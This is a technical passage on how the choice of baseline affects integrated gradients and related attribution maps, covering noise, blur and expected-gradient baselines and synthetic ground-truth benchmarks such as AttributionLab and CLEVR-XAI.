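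Whether a baseline is static, dynamic or stochastic affects which maps can be compared. With a static baseline, the scores for two photographs measure differences from the same image. With a dynamic one, the baseline's output $f(x')$ changes from photograph to photograph, so the totals required by completeness are measured from different values. With a stochastic baseline, two runs on the same photograph and network can give different maps, so the user needs to save the sampled baseline or average over many samples.

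### The image farthest from the input

The maximum-distance baseline is the valid image with the largest total absolute pixel difference from the input. Each pixel adds to this total independently, so a pixel darker than mid-grey becomes white and a lighter one becomes black. In a colour image, the rule applies to each channel separately, so pure red becomes cyan.

With a maximum-distance baseline, every pixel differs from its baseline value by at least half the range. The black skin of a killer whale, which gets no attribution with a black baseline, differs from this baseline by the full range. Some bias remains, because black and white pixels differ from the baseline by twice as much as mid-grey ones. Two is the largest this ratio can be, whereas with a single-colour baseline it has no upper limit.

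The drawback is that the difference between a pixel and its baseline changes sign abruptly at mid-grey. On a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 127 has a baseline of 255 and a difference of −128, while a pixel of value 128 has a baseline of 0 and a difference of +128. In a linear model, two such pixels with equal weights get opposite scores of equal size, although they look identical to a viewer.

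The earlier three-feature model, with weights (5, 1, 2) and input (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), is an extreme example of the problem. The first two features score −4.5 and 0.9. The third is mid-grey, equally far from black and white, so its score is 1.0 or −1.0 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

An absolute-value heatmap of a greyscale image would hide these changes of sign. In a colour image, summing the scores across channels can reduce a pixel's attribution to zero. For example, a red value of 0.51 and a green value of 0.49 with equal weights $w$ have scores of $0.51w$ and $-0.51w$, which cancel.

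The *Distill* article raises a different objection, that this baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph and so doesn't represent missing information. It is in effect a two-tone negative in which the outline of a high-contrast object is still visible.

This matters for any model that responds to outlines. Suppose the output is $|u - v|$, the contrast between two neighbouring patches regardless of which is lighter. The output is 1 at both the input (1, 0) and the maximum-distance baseline (0, 1), so the scores must sum to zero. Along the straight line between them, the slope for each patch is +1 on one half and −1 on the other. Each slope averages zero, so IG gives both patches a score of 0. A black baseline would give the light patch a score of 1.

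Haug and colleagues warn that in tabular data, the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier that does not represent the data.

### A blurred copy of the photograph

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Fong and Vedaldi had used blur to delete parts of an image, and the *Distill* article adopted the idea because a blurred picture matches people's intuition about missing information. With this baseline, fine detail counts as missing and broad areas of colour as present.

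With a blurred baseline, a pixel scores zero when it equals the average of its surroundings, as it does throughout any flat region, rather than when it matches one fixed colour. The article notes that this baseline favours high-frequency information, meaning pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the effect. The blur here is a plain three-pixel average, with the end pixels repeated beyond the border:

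| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Blurred baseline | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose the model adds up the brightness of the four pixels, so that each has a weight of 1. The scores are then the differences in the last row. Only the two pixels beside the edge get non-zero scores, and these have opposite signs. The scores sum to zero because blurring left the total brightness at 2.0. The model weights all four pixels equally and doesn't detect edges, so a bright outline on a blur-baseline map is weak evidence that a network relies on outlines.

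A wider blur removes larger details from the baseline. With no blur, the baseline equals the input and every score is zero. With a very wide blur, the baseline approaches a single colour, as Haug and colleagues point out. In the four-pixel example, that colour is the average, 0.5, and the differences between the input and the baseline become −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The flat regions now have nonzero scores, but a pixel of value 0.5 would have a score of zero. In an image of a killer whale, the middle of a black patch would get a nonzero score only if the blur were wide enough to mix in lighter surroundings.

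A narrow blur can also leave the object recognisable to the network. In that case $f(x')$ is close to $f(x)$, and the scores sum to nearly zero. Running the network on the blurred copy before computing the map would show whether this has happened.

### A single image of uniform noise

For the uniform baseline, the user draws every pixel at random from the valid range. This removes all the structure of the photograph, gives no advantage to edges, and does not single out any colour in advance.

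A single noise image still hides pixels, but at random. A pixel between 0.05 and 0.95 has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value. For a black or white pixel the chance is 5%, because half of the matching interval lies outside the range of pixel values. In a 224 by 224 greyscale image with mostly mid-range pixels, about 5,000 pixels would nearly match their baseline values. In a colour image, all three channels match this closely for only about one pixel in 1,000, so pixels rarely disappear completely, but each channel is affected as often as in greyscale.

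The sign of a pixel's score can also change from draw to draw. In a linear model, a pixel with value 0.6 and weight 1 has an average score of 0.1 over all possible baseline draws, with a standard deviation of 0.29. In 40% of draws, the baseline value is above 0.6 and the score is negative. A map from a single draw therefore mixes the network's behaviour with random speckle.

Margeloiu and colleagues used uniform noise for their skin-lesion maps because it does not systematically suppress dark pixels. In tabular data, however, random values can be meaningless. If a column encodes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, a uniform draw of 1.7 corresponds to none of them. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform draws may also fall outside the distribution that produced the data, because a uniform distribution is too simple to approximate columns of very different kinds.

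### Gaussian noise centred on the photograph

The Gaussian baseline is the photograph with random noise added. The noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ controls how much each pixel's value is likely to change. The exact value of each pixel counts as missing, but when $\sigma$ is small the baseline still shows the object clearly.

A single draw with a small $\sigma$ hides more pixels than uniform noise, because each pixel's most likely baseline value is its own value. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the baseline falls within 0.05 of the pixel 38% of the time. A larger $\sigma$ makes such close matches less frequent but pushes more values out of range. With $\sigma = 1$, which Margeloiu and colleagues used for their second noise baseline, 62% of draws for a mid-grey pixel would fall outside a range from 0 to 1.

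The *Distill* article truncates its noise to the valid range and says that the baseline therefore approaches uniform noise as $\sigma$ grows. This is true if the software redraws out-of-range values. If it instead moves them to the nearest end of the range, a very large $\sigma$ makes almost every pixel black or white with equal probability.

Random baselines also complicate comparisons between networks. Margeloiu and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in their random seed and found that IG maps with a Gaussian baseline varied considerably among them. They attributed the variation to noise in training, but the baseline also contributed unless every network was given the same noise image. The baseline was probably not the only cause, because plain gradient maps, which don't use one, also varied.

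### Expected gradients

The usual remedy for the accidents of a single draw is to average over many. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* introduced expected gradients in 2019 for this purpose. For baselines drawn from a distribution $D$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

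Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random draws, and $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The full expression is the average IG score over all the baselines in $D$.

In principle, the calculation needs one integral along the line from each baseline and another over the baselines. Expected gradients replaces both with one set of random samples:

1. Draw a baseline $x'$, usually a training image, and a random position $\alpha$ on the line from it to the input.
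2. Compute the gradient at that position and multiply it by $x_i - x'_i$.
3. Repeat this $k$ times and average the results.

Each baseline therefore needs only one gradient, whereas IG needs one for every step. The inventors needed fewer gradients because they wanted to control attributions during training, for instance by penalising a network when neighbouring pixels had very different scores. One sample per image at each training step was enough, since errors averaged out over many steps. They used 100 samples for the maps they displayed, and the *Distill* figures use 500.

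Completeness still holds, with the baseline's output replaced by an average:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

The *Distill* article found that expected gradients approached its required total more slowly than IG did with the same number of samples. It describes the choice between slower convergence and colour blindness as subjective. The extra error comes from the random choice of baselines. In the linear model, IG is exact with a single step, but expected gradients still varies with the baselines drawn. If a pixel's baseline values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and its weight is 1, the typical error after 500 samples is about 0.01. Halving it would take 2,000 samples.

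The 2019 paper also compared expected gradients with IG on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures that keep or mask the features ranked highest or lowest. Expected gradients scored better on 17 of them, usually by about 2%. The paper reported a probability of 0.00007 that chance would produce such a result, but the test assumes the measures are independent, when they are close variants computed on the same kind of data.

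### What averaging does in a linear model

In a linear model the gradient is always $w_i$, so the average score is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big)$$

This is the score that IG would give with one baseline, the average of all the baselines. The choice of distribution matters only through its mean:

| Baselines averaged | Score of feature $i$ | When the score is zero |
|---|---|---|
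| Uniform noise from 0 to 1 | $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$ | The pixel is mid-grey |
| Training samples with mean $\mu_i$ | $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ | The pixel equals its training mean |
| Untruncated Gaussian noise around $x$ | 0 | Always |

Averaging over uniform noise removes the speckle but gives the same map as a plain mid-grey image. Averaging over training samples instead makes the method blind to pixels at their mean value. If the network's preprocessing subtracts the mean training image, expected gradients and IG with a zero baseline give identical maps in this model.

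If most photographs in a medical training set have a dark lesion in the middle, the mean image is dark there too, so a typical lesion gets smaller scores than an unusually pale one. A pixel that has the same value in the input and in every training image scores exactly zero in any network, because it doesn't differ from any baseline.

A non-linear model can benefit more from averaging scores over several baselines. For example, the model could be the saturated function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), with a black and a white image as two equally likely baselines. IG gives each feature 0.5 against black and 0 against white, so the average is 0.25. Against the average of the two images, which is mid-grey, both features score 0. Averaging the scores is therefore different from averaging the baselines and computing one map, and in this example only averaging the scores shows that the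 features matter.

Averaging the maps for black and white baselines also improves the attribution for the contrast model $\max(0, u - v)$, because each patch gets half the credit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* argues that using several baselines reduces the chance that one biased baseline dominates the map. Martino and Tschiatschek likewise describe expected gradients as reducing the dependence on any single baseline. The user still has to choose a distribution of baselines.

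### Why Gaussian averaging cancels the linear part

In the last row of the table, Gaussian noise raises each pixel's value as often as it lowers it, so in a linear model the positive and negative scores cancel, whatever the weights. With a finite number of samples $k$, some noise remains, typically of size $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Software that rescales a heatmap to its brightest pixel would display this noise as if it were a real map.

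In a smooth non-linear model, the surviving score can be worked out from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the output near the photograph from its slopes and their rates of change. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) gives the expansion of IG up to second order. If the baseline is $x + \varepsilon$, and the signs follow the convention used here, it reads

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx -\varepsilon_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon_i^2 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

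For independent noise with mean zero, the averages of $\varepsilon_i$ and of $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ are zero, and the average of $\varepsilon_i^2$ is $\sigma^2$. This leaves

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The slope has dropped out, so the map now measures how sharply the output curves as each pixel changes, not how much the pixel contributes. For $f = x^2$, the score is $-\sigma^2$ at every input, whether the output is 1 or 100. For $f = x_1 x_2$, both scores are zero even though the function is non-linear and depends on both features, because it is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed.

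Many networks use units that compute $\max(0, z)$, which has a sharp corner at zero where a Taylor expansion fails, but the average score for such a unit can be calculated exactly. It is $-0.4\sigma$ when the input is 0 and only $-0.008\sigma$ when the input is $2\sigma$, so a unit well above its threshold contributes almost nothing.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* nevertheless recommends noise of this kind. It argues that a good baseline should differ from the input by a similar amount at every pixel, so that bright pixels gain no advantage over dark ones. It therefore proposes averaging over noise with zero mean and small variance. This noise does treat pixels of every brightness alike, but averaging the signed scores also cancels the first-order contributions, which make up the entire map in a linear model. The paper also says a baseline should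 lower the output significantly, but adding small noise to a photograph may barely change it.

Truncating the noise to the valid pixel range restores part of the linear term. Truncated noise can only brighten a black pixel, so the pixel's mean baseline value is above zero. When $\sigma$ is small compared with the range, the increase is about $0.4\sigma$ if the software clips out-of-range values and $0.8\sigma$ if it redraws them. White pixels darken by the same average amount. The truncated Gaussian maps in the *Distill* article therefore combine the effect of the output's curvature with a linear contribution that is largest for very dark and very bright pixels.

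### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is a technique that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make noisy maps clearer. It adds Gaussian noise to the photograph several times, computes a map each time and averages the maps. One version multiplies each gradient by the noisy image:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(x_i + \varepsilon_i^{j}\big)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon^{j})}{\partial x_i}$$

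Expected gradients with the untruncated Gaussian baseline looks much the same:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(-\varepsilon_i^{j}\big)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1 - \alpha^{j})\varepsilon^{j}\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The *Distill* article points out this resemblance and names two differences. SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the whole noisy image and expected gradients by the noise alone. SmoothGrad also takes every gradient at the noisy image, while expected gradients takes them at random points between that image and the photograph. (The article omits the minus sign in the second formula. This reverses the signs of the scores but doesn't affect its absolute-value maps.)

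SmoothGrad and expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline give different results even in a linear model. SmoothGrad averages to $w_i x_i$, the same as multiplying gradient by input, so it gives zero attribution to pixels of value zero. Expected gradients averages to zero for every pixel. A smooth and convincing SmoothGrad map is therefore no evidence that the Gaussian baseline works well in expected gradients.

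The article also suggests, but doesn't test, an explanation for why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one of them and ignore the rest. Independent noise makes their values less similar, which may spread the scores more evenly across neighbouring pixels.

### The maps of four photographs

The *Distill* comparison used Inception V4 and four photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The network classified all four correctly with high confidence. Readers can change the width of the blur and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and can switch between one random baseline and an average over many.

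The authors judged by eye that training samples, Gaussian noise and blur produced reasonable maps. They did not include the maximum-distance or uniform baselines in this judgement, although the uniform baseline did well when they removed the top-ranked pixels. They warned that four photographs were too few for confident conclusions, which would require much larger user studies.

The favourable verdict on blur is hard to interpret because its formula gives more weight to edges, and viewers hope to see an object's outline. The verdict on the Gaussian baseline has a similar weakness, because averaging cancels much of each pixel's ordinary contribution, so a map that looks sensible may not measure what the viewer wants to know. All the pictures come from a single network, and nobody knows which pixels it used.

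### Altered digits and misleading appearances

The *Distill* article uses an altered version of MNIST to show the danger of judging by appearance. In this version, a patch in the top left corner of every image has brightness $255 \times y/9$, where $y$ is the digit shown. The patch is black for a 0, white for a 9 and a shade of grey for each digit in between. A network trained on these images exceeded 99% accuracy.

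They then compared two maps. The first came from an edge detector with some smoothing, which does not use the network, and it traced the digit neatly. The second came from expected gradients with training samples as baselines, and it highlighted the corner. Most viewers would prefer the first map because people recognise digits by their strokes. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the second map was the correct one.

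In the same images, a correct map for one digit doesn't guarantee a correct map for another. With a black baseline, the corner of every 0 would score exactly zero, however much the network used it. With training samples as baselines, the patch's mean brightness is about 128 if all ten digits are equally common. A linear model would then give the corner small scores for a 4 or a 5, whose patches have brightnesses of 113 and 142, and much larger scores for a 0 or a 9. This is a prediction from the formula, not a measurement from the article, whose network was not linear.

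Adebayo and colleagues' test compares the maps of a trained network with those of a network with random weights. The *Distill* article describes a second altered dataset, designed to make this test misleading, in which noise is scattered across each digit and the brightness of the noise encodes the class. A trained network again exceeded 99% accuracy and an untrained one did no better than guessing, yet expected gradients gave the two networks similar maps. Someone who applied the test mechanically would reject expected gradients, even though an accurate network could have learned to identify the class from the scattered noise.

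## Experiments in which the correct answer is known

Removing the corner patch from the altered MNIST digits confirmed that the network relied on it, so a map that left the corner blank would have been wrong. Most comparisons of baselines have no such check, and two different maps may both be correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. Researchers have built several experiments in which they know more about the right answer, either because two networks should receive the same map or because they know which pixels matter.

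### Two networks with the same outputs

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. It had three layers of 1,024 units and reached 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network for these shifted digits without further training. It had the same weights as the first and differed only in its first-layer biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums.

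Suppose a first-layer unit computes $w \cdot x + b_1$, and the new encoding adds $m$ to the input. The corrected bias is

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

and the unit in the second network then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b_1 - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b_1$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so both networks have the same output and gradients for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a sound method should therefore give both networks the same map, a requirement they named input invariance.

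Plain gradient maps met the requirement, but gradient times input did not. IG failed with a zero vector as the baseline and passed with a black image, meaning an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second.

Suppose the input is a single pixel and the first network computes $2x$, so the second computes $2x + 2$. A dark grey pixel of 0.25 becomes −0.75 in the new encoding, and both networks output 0.5. With a baseline of zero, the pixel scores $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ in the first network and $2 \times (-0.75) = -1.5$ in the second. With black as the baseline, which is −1 in the new encoding, the second network's score is $2 \times (-0.75 + 1) = 0.5$, the same as the first's.

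### Shifting the baseline with the data

A defender of IG can reply that the zero vector stands for a different picture in each encoding. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two networks, then $f_2(u) = f_1(u - m)$ for any input $u$. Subtracting $m$ from every point on the line from a baseline $b$ to the shifted input $x + m$ gives the line from $b - m$ to $x$. The gradients along the two lines are equal, and so are the distances that each pixel moves. Therefore

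$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{f_2}(x + m;\ b) = \mathrm{IG}_i^{f_1}(x;\ b - m)$$

where the baseline follows the semicolon. Here $m$ is −1 everywhere, so a zero vector in the second network does the work of an all-ones vector in the first, which is a white image. The failed test had in effect compared a black baseline with a white one. On a digit made of pure white strokes on pure black, the first baseline lets only the strokes score and the second lets only the background score.

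If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, so that $b = x' + m$, the right-hand side becomes the first network's map for $x'$, and the two maps agree for any baseline and any shift. They also agree for DeepLIFT, because the first-layer activations match in both runs, and for occlusion if the fill value shifts too.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard to every digit, again with biases that cancelled it. Both IG baselines now failed, and a checkerboard appeared in the maps. This follows from the IG formula. If the pattern adds a positive amount $c$ to alternate squares and nothing to the rest, the lowest value in the dataset is still 0, so the "black" baseline is a plain image without the checkerboard.

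| Shift added to the data | Baseline in the second network | Equivalent baseline in the first | Agrees with the first network's black-baseline map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 everywhere | Zero vector | White image | No |
| −1 everywhere | Lowest pixel value (−1) | Black image | Yes |
| Checkerboard | Lowest pixel value (0) | Black, with −$c$ on alternate squares | No |
| Checkerboard | The checkerboard itself | Black image | Yes |

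The first three rows match the experiment, and the last follows from the formula. In the third row, a black background pixel on a marked square differs from its baseline by $c$, so it can receive a score even though the digit has no ink there.

They also computed a shift that would make a cat appear in the gradient times input map, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the IG maps, with either the zero vector or the black image as the baseline. They pointed out that a viewer would notice a cat on a digit, but that nobody could inspect an audio model's scores in this way.

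Whether a network can cancel a patterned shift depends on its first layer. In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weights for every pixel, so its bias can cancel any pattern. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same weights and biases at every position, so it can cancel a uniform shift, except at the image border, but not a checkerboard. To test patterned shifts on most image classifiers, researchers would have to add a step that subtracts the pattern before the first layer.

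Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that normalising the data to counter the shift would have restored agreement for many of the methods. Subtracting the training mean would do this, because the mean image also shifts by $m$. They warned, however, that normalisation might not work for other transformations.

Two networks with identical outputs can get different maps from a "zero baseline" if their inputs are encoded differently. The experiment does not show which baseline is right. A black, white or mid-grey baseline gives both networks the same map if it is shifted with the data, but each of the three colours gives a different map. The experiment used one small network and compared maps by eye, but this hardly matters because the result follows from algebra.

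### A network that counts coloured pixels

Judging the baseline itself requires knowing which pixels the network uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets a network's weights by hand so that these pixels are known. The network names the most common colour in an image. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a very dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Inside a patch, each pixel has an even chance of showing the patch's colour or the background.

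The network works in three stages:

1. A detector for each target colour outputs 1 at every pixel that matches the colour exactly and 0 at the others.
2. Convolutional layers add up the detections, giving one total per colour.
3. Further layers pass the totals on unchanged, and the network converts them to probabilities.

For a target colour $(R, G, B)$ and a pixel $(r, g, b)$, the detector computes

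$$C(r, g, b) = \max\big(0,\ I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where $I_N$ is 1 for the whole number $N$ and 0 for all others. The result is 1 only if all three channels match.

The correct map follows from this design. Pixels of the winning colour count as +1 because each adds to the winning total. Pixels of the other patch colours count as −1 because they raise competing totals and so lower the winner's probability. Background pixels count as 0.

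A purely hand-built counter would ignore every unfamiliar colour, but trained networks can behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs. To imitate this erratic behaviour, the designers added channels that activate for any colour other than the targets and the background, and connected them at random to the counting layers. Pure black, (0, 0, 0), activates these channels even though it looks almost the same as (20, 20, 20).

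They scored each map for precision, the share of its total score that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the correct map that it recovers. After rescaling the scores $a_j$ to lie between −1 and 1, with $g_j$ as the correct values,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|}$$

The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P + R)$, and a method passed if its F1 reached 0.5. IG and occlusion both failed with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and passed with the true background colour. The paper plots these scores without giving their values, but it describes the gain in precision as significant for IG and notable for occlusion.

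### Why the black baseline lowers precision

With a black baseline, every background pixel differs from its baseline by 20 in each channel, so IG can give it a score. As the pixel changes from black to the background colour, it passes through unfamiliar colours that keep the extra channels switched on, and these channels switch off when it reaches the background colour. The background pixels therefore change the output, in a direction made arbitrary by the random connections. Zhang and colleagues saw IG assign positive and negative scores to the background at random.

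There are many background pixels, so even small scores on them add up. If the relevant pixels had a total absolute score of 300 and the background had 700, precision would be 0.3. Even with perfect recall, F1 would be $0.6/1.3$, or about 0.46, which fails.

Occlusion fails for a similar reason. The experiment used squares 5 pixels wide, so a black square over empty background introduces 25 pixels of an unfamiliar colour and can change the output even though it hides nothing. A square of the background colour would not change the image. Scores inside the patches would still be somewhat imprecise, because background-coloured pixels there receive the same score as the coloured pixels under the same square.

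IG's improvement is partly due to baseline blindness. When the baseline is the true background, every background pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the network computes. Only relevant pixels can have nonzero scores, so if the comparison ignores signs, precision is 1 even for a network with random weights. A recall of one third is then enough to pass. The network's computation affects only the recall and, if the comparison uses them, the signs.

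Whether the black-baseline map is wrong is also debatable. The dark grey background changes this network's output relative to an all-black image, and completeness requires IG to account for that change. The answer key gives the background zero because its designers defined relevance as the effect of adding a pixel to that background or removing it. The map correctly attributes the difference in output between the image and an all-black one, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which colours the network counts.

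A simpler network from the same paper counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. The all-zero baseline is the true one for this task, and IG had the best possible precision and recall on nearly every image. DeepSHAP, a method developed from DeepLIFT, did equally well. In the colour task, DeepSHAP with an all-zero baseline found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. The paper attributes this mainly to the method. The baseline may also have contributed, since the paper tested the true background only with IG and occlusion.

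Two details make the IG result less certain. The appendix is inconsistent about the baseline for ordinary IG, listing the true background as the setting in one place but giving (0, 0, 0) as the reason for the poor maps in another. The colour detectors also make the integral hard to approximate. On the line from the background to an orange of (255, 127, 0), the detector stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the distance, so among 300 evenly spaced points only the endpoint falls in that stretch. The listed settings omit the number of steps used, and numerical error could have affected the maps for both baselines.

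### Questions about objects on a grey surface

*AttributionLab* gives up realism to be certain which attribution is correct. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) had instead studied a trained network, which is more realistic but leaves the correct attribution less certain. The network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects on a grey surface. For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on a single object, and the researchers treated that object's pixels as the relevant ones. The network answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, and the researchers evaluated maps only for correct answers.

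They measured mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on the target object, and rank accuracy. To compute rank accuracy for an object of $K$ pixels, they took the $K$ highest-scoring pixels and found the share that lay on the object. IG gave these results:

| Baseline | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (black in this encoding) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Mean colour of the training images | 0.71 | 0.53 |

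The mean training image, a third baseline, did almost as well as the mean colour. Numerical error is unlikely to have caused the gap, because the researchers used up to 30,000 steps per image and discarded maps whose totals missed the completeness target by more than 1%.

Most of each scene is grey, so the mean colour is grey too. Surface pixels are therefore close to the mean-colour baseline and get small scores, but they can get large scores with a black baseline. Squaring the scores to measure mass accuracy widened this difference. If two pixels have equal slopes and differ from the baseline by 0.05 and 0.5, the second pixel's score is 10 times the first's before squaring and 100 times after.

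Suppressing the background explains only part of the result. With the mean-colour baseline, 97% of the score fell on objects, but each scene contained 6.5 objects on average. A map that spread its score evenly over all of them would have a mass accuracy of about 0.2. The actual mass accuracy was 0.71, so IG also separated the target from the other objects, which requires information from the network.

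Arras and colleagues used the same object masks to choose the best of the three baselines and the best of ten ways to combine colour channels, and then to score the results. They acknowledged that a user normally has no such masks. The score of 0.71 is therefore a best case, although choosing among three baselines cannot by itself create a gap this wide. The average may also hide weaker results for grey objects, which, according to the formula, a grey baseline would fade along with the surface.

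The masks rest on the assumption that the network uses only the target object's pixels, but a trained network could also use an object's shadow to recognise its shape. To test this, the researchers looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. IG scored 0.70 and 0.54 on these questions, almost the same as on the full set. This supports the masks, but it doesn't prove that the assumption holds for any particular question.

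### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later benchmarks put more emphasis on knowing the model as well as the data. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs synthetic datasets with small hand-built networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. One pair tests a feature for which zero is a meaningful value, like the blood sugar of 0 in the earlier medical example. The feature's correct score is not zero even when its value is, so IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion must all fail this test with a zero baseline.

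In other benchmarks, the answer key itself contains a baseline. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution on synthetic tables with 20 features, of which only five matter in its linear dataset. It defines the correct score of feature $j$ there as

$$\frac{|w_j(x_j - \mu_j)|}{\sum_k |w_k(x_k - \mu_k)|}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight for the class in question, $\mu_j$ is its training mean, and the sum runs over the five features that matter. Apart from the absolute values and the scaling, this is IG's score for a linear model with the mean as baseline. For a model that had learned the rule perfectly, IG would therefore match the key with that baseline and usually miss it with any other, though its scores would be exact in both cases. The benchmark uses the mean throughout, so a good result for IG says little about whether the mean is the best choice.

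*FlyHack* (2026) avoids this circularity by treating each kind of replacement as a separate question. It scores connections, rather than input features, in a model of fly vision whose structure follows a map of real neural connections. To establish the correct answers, the experiment replaces each connection's signal in turn with zero, an average from held-out data or a value from a contrasting case. Each kind of replacement gives its own ranking of the connections, and the study compares IG with both the matching ranking and mismatched ones.

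Matching the baseline did not remove all the errors. With the held-out average, some of the 20 most influential connections fell outside IG's top 40. One reason may be that IG moves all 604 connections together, while the answer key comes from replacing them one at a time.

The large gains from a matching background may not carry over to photographs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines on trained image classifiers. The constant ones, which include zeros, ones and average colours, scored within 8.4% of each other on two measures of how well the map locates the labelled object, probably because photographs have no single background colour for a constant baseline to match. The object's location is also not a known correct answer for the map, because a network may recognise an object partly from its surroundings.

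### Whether a trained network has a true baseline

The counting network has a true baseline because its designers reserved one colour that adds nothing to any total and doesn't activate the extra channels. Without those channels, black would be equally neutral, since neither colour would affect the network's output and exact IG would give the background a score of zero with either as the baseline.

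A trained network need not have any such value. For a linear model, any baseline $b$ allows the same function to be written as

$$c + \sum_i w_i x_i = \Big(c + \sum_i w_i b_i\Big) + \sum_i w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

The bracket on the right is a new constant, so any choice of $b$ can be treated as the point at which no feature contributes. Kindermans and colleagues used the same arithmetic to absorb an input shift into the biases. The function does not determine which baseline to use, so the choice must be based on the data or the user's question.

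Non-linear networks may have flat regions where a pixel's value makes no difference, but these can depend on the other pixels. In the earlier contrast model, $\max(0, u - v)$, changes to the dark patch $v$ have no effect while $v$ is above $u$, so the flat region starts at 0.3 if $u$ is 0.3 and at 0.9 if $u$ is 0.9. Only white is always in the flat region, but white also hides a bright patch in the same position if the network responds to the opposite contrast elsewhere. A network that combines many such comparisons need not have a colour that is neutral everywhere.

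It can also be unclear which features are relevant to a trained network. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one for each class, with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. The designers intended both shapes to matter. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the small shapes. With only the central shapes, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Judged by the designers' intentions, a map that ignored the centre would have been marked wrong even though it described the network correctly.

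A dataset of two images makes such shortcuts easy to learn, so the example shows that they can occur but not how often. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) raises the same concern about real photographs, arguing that the correct map for them is generally undefined because nobody knows in advance which cues a network has learned. It instead trains networks on coloured shapes placed over crowded cartoon backgrounds and tests them with different backgrounds. This makes the background less useful as a shortcut, but a network could still recognise a square from its corners alone.

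Building the network by hand removes this doubt, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes earlier work that did so with rule-based classifiers. Hand-built networks are less realistic, however, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counter does not fully resemble a trained network. They also ran IG and occlusion on VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The maps highlighted different objects in the same picture depending on the baseline, but there was no known correct answer for which objects the network had used.

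## Changes measured in trained models and scientific applications

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for most trained networks, including VGG16. When a new baseline changes the map, the calculation may be unstable, or the new baseline may set up a different comparison. The size of the change does not show which explanation is right. To find out, a user needs to know how stable each map is when the baseline stays fixed and what each baseline represents.

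### Blur radius in learned masks

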